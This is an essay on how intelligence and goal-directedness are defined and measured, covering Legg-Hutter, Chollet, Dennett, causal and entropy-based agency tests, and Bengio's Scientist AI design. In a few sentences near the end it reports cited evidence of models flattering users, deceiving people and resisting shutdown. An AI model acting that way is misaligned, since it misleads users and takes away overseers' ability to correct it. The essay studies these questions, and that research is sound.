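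Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a 3-bit program and a chess-like game with a 6-bit program. (Real programs would be much longer.) The guessing game has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and the chess-like game has a weight of 2⁻⁶, or 1/64. A specialist plays the chess-like game perfectly but is hopeless at the guessing game. A novice learns the guessing game quickly but is still poor at the chess-like game.

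| Agent | Reward in guessing game | Reward in chess-like game | Weighted sum | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1/8 + 1.0/64 | 0.028 |
| Novice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/8 + 0.2/64 | 0.103 |

The specialist would beat the novice by 1.1 to 1.0 if the scores were unweighted, but the weights give the novice more than three and a half times the specialist's score.

Like Chollet's formula, the measure relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

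### Where the reward comes from

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent does not choose what earns a reward. They consider placing the reward inside the agent, since the pain of touching a hot stove is in the person. They decide against it because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They say the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they make this system part of the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats the reward function as part of the environment, along with the environment's dynamics.

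The definition therefore requires goal pursuit but not goal-setting. An agent that chose its own final goals would gain nothing from them unless pursuing them also earned reward. The agent does have to do some goal inference, since nobody tells it what the rewards are for. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this has a drawback, familiar from animal research. A subject that fails may have been unable to solve the task, or may never have worked out what the task was.

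Pursuing a goal here doesn't require wanting the reward, because an agent is any rule that selects the next action from the history so far. But the agent's behaviour does have to respond to reward. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) showed this by extending the measure to include punishments, or negative rewards. Every environment then has a mirror image that punishes whatever the original rewards, and the two have equal weight if the programming language used to measure complexity is suitably symmetrical. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other and its score is zero.

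People usually contrast Legg and Hutter's definition with Chollet's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* groups definitions of AGI into families and identifies Chollet's as the one that rejects intelligence as a quantity of performance. Chollet also describes his approach as "a very different perspective" from universal intelligence. But in both definitions the goals come from outside the system, through Chollet's scoring function or Legg and Hutter's reward. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that Chollet's definition neither requires nor rules out autonomous goal-setting, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's.

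*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) goes further and says that Chollet's definition "descends from Legg-Hutter", since both measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. Bennett also notes that Legg and Hutter implicitly treat intelligence as separable from goals. Researchers who define intelligence as the achievement of goals need not reject the separation thesis, because on their definition the goal can be anyone's.

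### Specialists, novices and look-up tables

The main disagreement is about how to treat the knowledge and practice a system brings to the test. Chollet reads Legg and Hutter's definition as combining skill ("achieving goals") with generality ("in a wide range of environments"). He complains that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more prior knowledge or practice. He directs this complaint at skill tests in general, and criticises Legg and Hutter by name only for using a single absolute scale. But the complaint applies to their measure too, because Υ contains no term for what an agent knew before its first turn or how long it had practised.

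Under both Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's, a fast novice is more intelligent than a heavily trained specialist, at least when the specialist is narrow. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that records how much reward followed each action in each situation. Nine times out of ten the learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess but can do nothing else. The learner gets the higher score because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

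Chollet reaches the same ranking in a different way. He recommends comparing two systems at a level of skill that both can reach. A person who learns to play passable chess in an afternoon needs far less practice to reach that level than a program trained on millions of games, even if the program later becomes world champion.

Legg and Hutter can therefore reply to Chollet that averaging over all environments already rewards learning. No agent can know in advance which environment it is in, and an agent that finds out slowly loses reward. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and the reward halves on every turn. An agent that takes ten turns to notice the pattern has less than a thousandth of the total reward left to earn. Legg and Hutter say their measure ignores how much computation an agent uses but does test how quickly the agent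 learns from data.

The reply works against narrow specialists, and it partly answers the complaint about experience, because slow learning during the test lowers the score. It doesn't answer the complaint about priors. A gigantic table could list an action for every possible history up to some length, with each action copied from AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but cannot run on any computer. Since the total reward in each environment is limited, a long enough table would come as close as one liked to AIXI's score.

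Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. Responding to a similar example from the philosopher Ned Block, they say they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or relies on an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems. Under Chollet's definition, the table would score close to zero because it already contained the solutions, and a fast novice that started with almost nothing would score far higher. The two definitions differ most sharply over the table and the novice, and this difference has nothing to do with goals.

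The reply also depends on the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language used to measure complexity, so Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula applies here too. If the language in the two-game example encoded the chess-like game in 3 bits and the guessing game in 6, the specialist would score 0.127 and the novice 0.038. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a much stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any policy a computer can follow, including one that learns nothing, they constructed an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy and gives no further reward after a single departure from it. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, an agent that follows the policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, while AIXI comes arbitrarily close to the minimum.

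Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple, but they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right one. Averaging rewards learning only if the average is fair, and the theory has no criterion for fairness.

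### The planner and the question-answerer

An ordinary route planner scores low under both definitions. It scores low under Legg and Hutter's because it does badly at almost everything except finding routes, and under Chollet's because programmers built in the whole procedure. A planner that quickly learns ferry timetables and hospital rosters scores higher on both, provided it can use rewards or feedback to improve. Chollet's definition lets an evaluator limit the scope to scheduling, and this planner might then count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's allows no such limit, so every simple game the planner couldn't learn would lower its score. The planner's lack of desires affects neither score.

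In Legg and Hutter's framework, the question-answering system counts as an agent even though it does nothing but type answers, because an action is just a symbol that the agent sends. An exam is an environment in which the questions are observations, the answers are actions, and the marks are rewards.

The system could even take part in their playground game. Resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting. After each turn, someone could show the system the full record, ask what to do next and make the move. If it answered "climb", it would get the same score as a robot that climbed.

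The system could score very well overall if it used the marks to change its answers. If it gave the same answers whatever marks it received, it would score exactly zero on Alexander and Hutter's version, however good the answers were, which is a strange result for a system that can explain quantum mechanics or draft a contract. It would score zero because for every examiner who rewarded its answers, an equally weighted examiner would punish them.

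Chollet's definition has no mirror-image examiners, so the system could do well by working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples and writing programs that applied them to new cases. But anything relevant it had absorbed from its training text would count as priors and lower its score. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, counts only performance from the first question onward.

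## How to tell whether a system has goals

Legg and Hutter's framework counts anything that sends symbols as an agent, so it provides no way to identify a system that lacks goals. Evaluating the separation thesis requires one, because nobody can tell whether intelligence ever occurs without goals unless they can explain why a mouse has goals and a rock doesn't. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests, and an ordinary route planner passes some and fails others.

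### Goals as predictions that work

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, as when someone trusts an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

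Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the third method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, and that nothing further has to be found inside it. He applies the method to people, clams, chess computers and the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

The thermostat is a weak case, though. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18. We can predict that it will switch the heating on by taking the intentional stance, on which it wants the room at 20 and believes the room is colder. The design stance always gives the same prediction, and more simply, because the thermostat is built to switch the heating on below 20. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into a requirement called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and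 smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of that behaviour and nothing else. "It wants food" meets this condition because it brings the cases together. "It wants 20 degrees" adds nothing, because one mechanism already covers everything a thermostat does.

The planner is harder to classify. A driver who knows the streets can predict its answer by working out which route is fastest. That looks like crediting the planner with a goal, but it may only be taking the design stance, because programmers designed the planner to find the fastest route.

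### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper objects to judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

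Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing right gives it only a 30 per cent chance, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left.

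Two further checks complete the test. The first separates what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If an experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops caring how slippery the floor is, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. This is a formal version of cancelling the taxi passenger's trip to see whether the driver still wants the ring road. The second check cuts off the effects of the system's own choices. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a square regardless of what it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adjust its choices to where the cheese usually is.

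A thermostat alone does not count as an agent, because it would not change its behavior if its actions had different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep the heater on and the room will keep getting colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

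Kenton and colleagues do not discuss route planners, but their conditions can be applied to one. Unlike the mouse's choices, an ordinary planner's directions don't depend on what they achieve. If drivers began turning left whenever the planner told them to turn right, it would give the same directions as before. It does revise its directions when traffic changes, but it would do so even if the driver ignored them completely and they had no effect on when anyone arrived.

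The planner that quickly learns ferry timetables and hospital rosters may or may not be an agent, depending on how it learns. If it learns from the results of its own advice, it is an agent, because it will change what it tells drivers when those told to turn right keep arriving late. If it works out each new rule from a few solved examples, it will give the same answers whether or not anyone uses them, so it isn't an agent, for the same reason the ordinary planner isn't.

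Most trained game-playing programs also fail this criterion for agency, because their developers freeze them after training. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, since it would have produced a different program in a different environment. Chollet likewise counts the training procedure, rather than the finished network, as the intelligent system. So his criterion for intelligence and this criterion for agency often identify the same system. That gives some support to the practical version of the entanglement thesis, but only for pursuing goals, not setting them, because the trainers decide what earns a good score.

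A language model run as an agent is a less clear case. Its developers have usually frozen it too, but a user can tell it in words that two buttons have swapped functions, and it may then press the other one. Kenton and colleagues mention informing a human in the same way.

### Scoring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, partly for use in safety assessments. They also found one step of the earlier test arbitrary, because it requires the modeller to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms" without defining what a mechanism is. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the modeller adds these labels.

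Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), puts a number on Dennett's idea. It compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does:

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ over D of ( log π′(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour and U is the goal under test. D is a decision, O is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The candidates for π′ are model behaviours, one for each level of success at the goal. Each is the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so using it means assuming nothing about the system except its level of success. The score uses the candidate that best predicts what the system does.

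For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is to its left or right and go towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the model's average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG for getting cheese |
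|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes near the cheese, as in the bottom row, is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that always goes near it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

A thermostat that always switches correctly would score 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The formula compares the goal only with random guessing, not with a simple mechanical explanation, so the unity condition has no effect on the score. Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 routes, only one of which is fastest, and the driver always follows its advice. The planner's score for early arrival is log 1,000, or 6.9, ten times the mouse's. If the driver stays at home, the planner does the same calculation but scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved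 that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence.

So the ordinary planner has no goals by the causal test, and is strongly goal-directed by MEG as long as somebody is listening.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid in which a simulated agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. Each time, they scored the best possible behaviour, first for the goal they had set and then for whichever goal a search found to fit best.

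| Squares in the goal | MEG for the goal they set | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score falls by about half because many behaviours succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal. The second stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal covering only those squares would predict its path better than its actual goal.

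Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this kind of ambiguity as a fundamental problem. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

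Ambiguity about which goal a system has weakens the separation thesis less than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion suggests. We can doubt whether the mouse wants cheese or an end to hunger without doubting that it has a goal.

### What language models do with a goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the more recent of two studies of language models, examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, was asked to cross grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze visible. It chose the best moves less often as the mazes got larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features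 of the layout.

In the most revealing tests, Arghal and colleagues put a key in the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally good paths, it took the one with the useless key 67 per cent of the time.

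A model that fetches a key to open a door is choosing a subgoal. If it still fetches the key when there is no door, it is pursuing the target without the original purpose, which was the sign of goal-setting in the example of the taxi driver and the accordion. But few people would say that the model had decided to collect keys. Keys in stories and games usually open something, and a habit learned from them would explain the behaviour just as well. Removing the original purpose can therefore rule out a mere subgoal, but the behaviour may still be a habit.

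Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and its goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Knowing the map helps in interpreting the model's behaviour, because a move that looks aimless in the real maze may be sensible on a slightly wrong map. But a satnav also contains a map and a plan, so finding them does not settle whether the model wants anything.

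An earlier study tried to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities for a goal it has been given. A weak student who works hard is goal-directed in this sense, and a brilliant one who can't be bothered is not. Their score is

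GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average. Given how well the model measures blocks, it should reach 17, but it reaches 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5, even if a perfect builder could have reached 18.

To estimate the middle figure, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and simulated what a model would achieve if it used them all. In one task, the model could measure blocks as often as it liked with an unreliable ruler, and then had to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, it had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added the building, with random slips and irrelevant Wikipedia passages as distractions, and a fourth combined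 everything. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

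More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

This is modest evidence for the separation thesis. The more capable models were not reliably more goal-directed, but all of them had some ability and some goal-directedness, and the pattern might change across a wider range of models. It is also unclear why the scores were low. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to be brief or to finish promptly, so a model that took too few measurements could have been diligently pursuing another goal. They measured only the pursuit of goals given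 in the prompt, so their results are not evidence about goal-setting.

### Does agency depend on how one looks?

Each of these tests requires the tester to choose something first, such as which variables to include or which goal to try. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could avoid this. Their argument has six premises:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
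2. Where the boundary lies depends on where an observer draws it.
3. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes.
4. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on a rule for excluding trivial ones.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count.
6. All these choices are arbitrary.

So whether a system has agency depends on arbitrary choices, which they call a *reference frame*.

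The first premise follows Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, with its last condition split in two. Abel and colleagues illustrate the second with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same question arises about the software harness around a language model run as an agent.

The third premise has support from Kenton and colleagues, who say that what counts as a decision in their models depends on which variables the modeller includes. The fifth holds for the route planner, which is adaptive if judged by its routes, since they change with the traffic, but fixed if judged by the procedure that produces them, which never changes.

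The fourth premise matters most here. Any system can be described as pursuing some goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which could be said to have that as its goal, and a rock that could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Some further rule has to exclude these cases. Biological theorists would require that the system maintain itself, and Dennett would require that describing it as having goals help predict its behaviour.

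The sixth premise is the weakest. Having to choose a frame does not make every choice equally good. A car's speed also depends on the frame, since it is zero relative to the driver's seat, but the road is the right frame for enforcing a speed limit. Abel and colleagues leave room for this objection. They present a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and suggest looking for principles for choosing between frames, perhaps based on predictive or explanatory power.

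If all frames were equally good, the separation thesis would be either trivial or false. It is trivially true that some intelligent system lacks agency in at least one frame, because a physicist can describe even a person as a collection of particles. If the thesis means that some intelligent system lacks agency in every frame, it is false, because even a rock has a goal in some frame. The entanglement thesis would be true if everything is an agent in some frame, but it would not distinguish intelligent systems from anything else. The two sides have a real disagreement only if some frames are better than others.

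In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, even if no one has thought of that description. People's eyes and interests affect only which patterns they notice. For example, a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with a few dots out of place, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer, so the bars are a real pattern.

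Goals can shorten descriptions in the same way. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90 per cent of a chess opponent's legal moves. If the actual move is always among the rest, this saves about 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over forty moves, minus the bits needed to state the goal once. The rock's goal of seeming like a rock saves no bits. The thermostat's goal saves some compared with guessing, but a one-line description of its switch saves just as many.

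A being that knew all of physics could predict what people do without attributing goals to them, but it would not understand why attributing goals also works. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts people's movements by physics alone. An Earthling who knows what the people want easily reaches the same prediction, and the Martian cannot understand how.

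Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula also applies to counting bits, since the choice of language is also a frame. But the number of bits a good description saves grows with the length of the record, while the effect of changing the language does not, so the objection weakens as evidence accumulates. Under a stricter standard proposed by Millhouse (2021), a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude goals that can be attributed to a system only through elaborate interpretation.

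However, choosing the best frame does not automatically help the separation thesis. Predicting the question-answering system's answers by tracing its internal calculations is hopeless, but assuming that it is trying to answer correctly works well, and works better the more capable the system is. By Dennett's standard, then, a system that is very good at answering questions would have the goal of answering them. A defender of the separation thesis can reply that the design stance gives the same predictions without assuming that the system is trying to do anything, just as we can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without assuming that it is trying to.

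The two descriptions imply different behavior when the answers have consequences. Suppose a correct answer would lead users to stop asking questions. A system that wanted to give as many correct answers as possible would have a reason to withhold it, while a system that only answers what it is asked would give it anyway. Past answers may fit both descriptions equally well, so telling them apart requires the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues propose, in which researchers change the effects of the answers and check whether the answers change too.

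## The case that intelligence can exist without goals of its own

Chollet calls intelligence a tool, and a system that gives the same answers whatever their effects comes close to what he means. He explained the idea to the physicist Sean Carroll in June 2024, in *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*. When Carroll raised the fear that AI will take over the world, Chollet replied that it rests on misconceptions about intelligence. He described intelligence as an ability to find a way through new situations, which "does not entail that the system should have goals of its own", or its own values.

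Chollet used the same comparison with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. In many strategy video games, fog hides the parts of the map that a player has not explored, and the parts explored earlier may have changed since. Chollet imagines a similar map of possible future situations. Intelligence finds routes across it: "Once you set a goal, it will tell you how to get there". A player with a complete, unchanging map could memorise every route and would not need intelligence.

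The goal in that sentence comes from "you", the user. In his 2018 essay *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, Chollet had already recommended that users control the goals of the algorithms that select what they see online, and use those algorithms for their own purposes as they would use a search engine. But that was advice about how to build AI, whereas his claim to Carroll was about what intelligence is.

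Chollet also told Carroll that something like Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, would require more than intelligence. Engineers would also have to give the machine the ability to set its own goals, values on which to base them, and autonomy, by which he meant perceiving and acting without people in between. He thought such a machine would start to be dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent. He compared intelligence alone to efficient energy, which people can use for clean power or for a bomb.

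His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to turn information into ways of handling new situations.
2. Finding the way to a destination does not require choosing the destination.
3. Whoever uses the system can choose it instead.
4. So a system can be highly intelligent without goals of its own.
5. Machines get goals, values and autonomy only if engineers deliberately add them.
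6. So an intelligent machine will not compete with humanity unless engineers build it to, although people may still misuse it.

The separation thesis is step 4. It doesn't depend on step 5, so someone can reject Chollet's reassurance about safety and still agree with him about intelligence.

### Objections to the tool argument

One objection to Chollet's definition draws on his own textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, which describes brains as "responsible for behavior generation" in its account of evolution. If the purpose of intelligence is to produce behaviour, a machine that never does anything for itself may only resemble something intelligent.

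But an ability can do more than it evolved to do. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and people prove theorems about infinite sets with brains that evolved for finding food and allies. The plaster heart fails as a heart because it can't pump, whereas a machine that works out how to handle an unfamiliar situation has the ability in question, even if someone else acts on the result.

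*Deep Learning with Python* also describes a "shortcut rule" that helps explain why animals have drives as well as intelligence. The rule is that people who optimise one measure of success achieve it but sacrifice everything else. Netflix once offered a million dollars for the most accurate film recommendations, and the winning system was too complicated for the company to use. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so it produced animals that want food and mates. Developers who selected only for adapting to unfamiliar puzzles would have no such reason to produce machines that want things. But by the same rule, developers who reward a machine for finishing long jobs unsupervised should expect it to develop whatever persistence helps it finish.

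Another objection to the pathfinding comparison is that players clear the fog by sending out scouts, so finding a route may require choosing what to explore, as researchers who study self-directed learning argue. Chollet can accept this, because the scouts serve a destination that someone has already chosen, and the scouting stops when the game ends. His later plans are harder to reconcile with the tool view. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he intended the third ARC benchmark to assess a model's agency, which the article describes as the capacity to set and pursue goals independently. If intelligence doesn't require that capacity, there is no obvious reason to include it in a test of intelligence.

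A system's goals also don't come only from its user. An article in Quanta Magazine gives the example of someone who tells a powerful AI, "make my home eco-friendly". The user hasn't said how cold the house may get or how much to spend, so the machine has to decide. It may use defaults that the programmers chose. If there are none, it will follow preferences left over from its training, which perhaps nobody chose. Chollet's conclusion still holds, because the machine didn't choose those preferences either, but the user may control much less than the word "tool" suggests.

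The weakest part of the argument is Chollet's claim, made to Carroll, that to create a danger, people would have to "engineer the danger very deliberately". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe two ways goal-directed behaviour can arise without anyone specifying it. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards the model for answers that evaluators like, which creates an incentive to influence people rather than just inform them. They cite evidence of models flattering users, deceiving people, and resisting shutdown when they have not finished a task.

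These findings undermine the inference that, because intelligence does not entail goals, an intelligent machine will not have goals unless we add them. Even if intelligence does not require goals, they could still arise in a machine without anyone putting them there.

Chollet's standard for autonomy is questionable too. He told Carroll that no machine had autonomy, if only because machines depend on people for power and cannot maintain themselves. But a patient on a ventilator also depends on other people for power and can still have plans. A machine could likewise pursue a goal for months on electricity that someone else supplied.

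### Beliefs without action

Another argument for separating intelligence from agency starts from the distinction philosophers draw between epistemic rationality (believing what the evidence supports) and instrumental rationality (taking effective steps towards one's ends). A system that drew accurate conclusions about unfamiliar subjects from limited evidence would be intelligent in an important respect. If it could do this without being able or disposed to act, intelligence would not require agency.

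In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and follow the local weather with great interest. They form beliefs about whether it will rain, but they cannot move or speak and have no disposition to do either. If they are possible, a mind can think without any capacity for action.

The Weather Watchers, however, have desires. They hope for sunshine, so they are at most an example of intelligence without action, and the separation thesis also needs an example of intelligence without goals. One could try to imagine them making forecasts without hoping for anything. A critic would reply that reasoning well already involves the goal of having true beliefs.

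Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) answers this critic with an example. Someone looking forward to a film overhears how it ends. They did not want to know, and knowing spoils their evening, but they still have excellent reason to believe what they heard. The evidence supports the belief whether or not the belief serves any of their goals.

The film example shows that evidence can justify a belief without a goal, but not that a mind without goals would look for evidence or draw useful conclusions from it. Any set of facts has endless consequences, most of them worthless. A Weather Watcher that cared about nothing might spend a thunderstorm counting the raindrops that fell on each leaf. Something has to select the questions worth answering. People do this partly out of curiosity, while the users of a question-answering system can do it for the system.

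Some philosophers also hold that having a belief partly consists in being disposed to act on it. On this view, a person who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, and the Weather Watchers have no real beliefs because nothing would ever lead them to act. Someone who accepts this can restate the argument in terms of predictions instead of beliefs, since predictions need only be accurate. One sign of accuracy is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they gave a 70 per cent chance. But in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying "30 per cent" every morning. An intelligent predictor would also have to distinguish wet days from dry ones, and do so in unfamiliar climates.

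### A machine that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building such a machine, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One use they suggested was as a research tool for safely developing even more capable AI, a job they considered too dangerous to give to AI agents. Bengio and Richardson's 2026 paper works out the design in more detail.

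An ordinary language model learns from text as it stands, including boasts, threats and lies, whereas Scientist AI would learn from text that records who claimed what, and when. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses the design as part of a wider system of safeguards, gives the example of a company saying its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this and leave open whether it is true.

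Suppose the product has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before the company says anything. Companies describe safe products as safe 95 per cent of the time, and unsafe ones 80 per cent of the time. After the statement, the probability that the product is safe is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The company's statement hardly changes the probability that the product is safe, because the company would probably have made it even if the product were unsafe. A model that took the statement as fact would be certain that the product was safe.

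The central component, the *Predictor*, receives a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns a probability, Q(*y* | *x*). Bengio and colleagues want this probability to approximate the one an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from fixed prior probabilities and updating on all the data. A second component, the *Explainer*, can generate intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a proof sketch may justify more confidence than a direct guess.

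The most important requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, which means that no adjustment to the Predictor may depend on what happens when people use its predictions. If developers rewarded a Predictor for correctly forecasting whether a bank will fail, it could learn that an alarming forecast starts a run on the bank and so comes true. Under consequence-invariant training, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is not rewarded for causing a run. It can still predict that an alarming forecast would cause one, but it has no incentive to cause or prevent it. In terms of the causal test for agency, changing the effects of its answers would give it no incentive to change the answers.

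A public forecast of the bank's failure can also be self-fulfilling. If publishing "5 per cent" leaves the bank with a 5 per cent chance of failure, and publishing "90 per cent" sets off a run that raises the chance to 90 per cent, both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the Predictor should give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests restricting the Predictor to counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the answer.

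Ordinary software called the scaffold controls how predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold converts each probability to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. If the chance of harm is 2 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it, the difference is log(0.02/0.98) − log(0.01/0.99), or about 0.70. The scaffold would withhold the answer if the threshold were 0.5 and release it if the threshold were 1.

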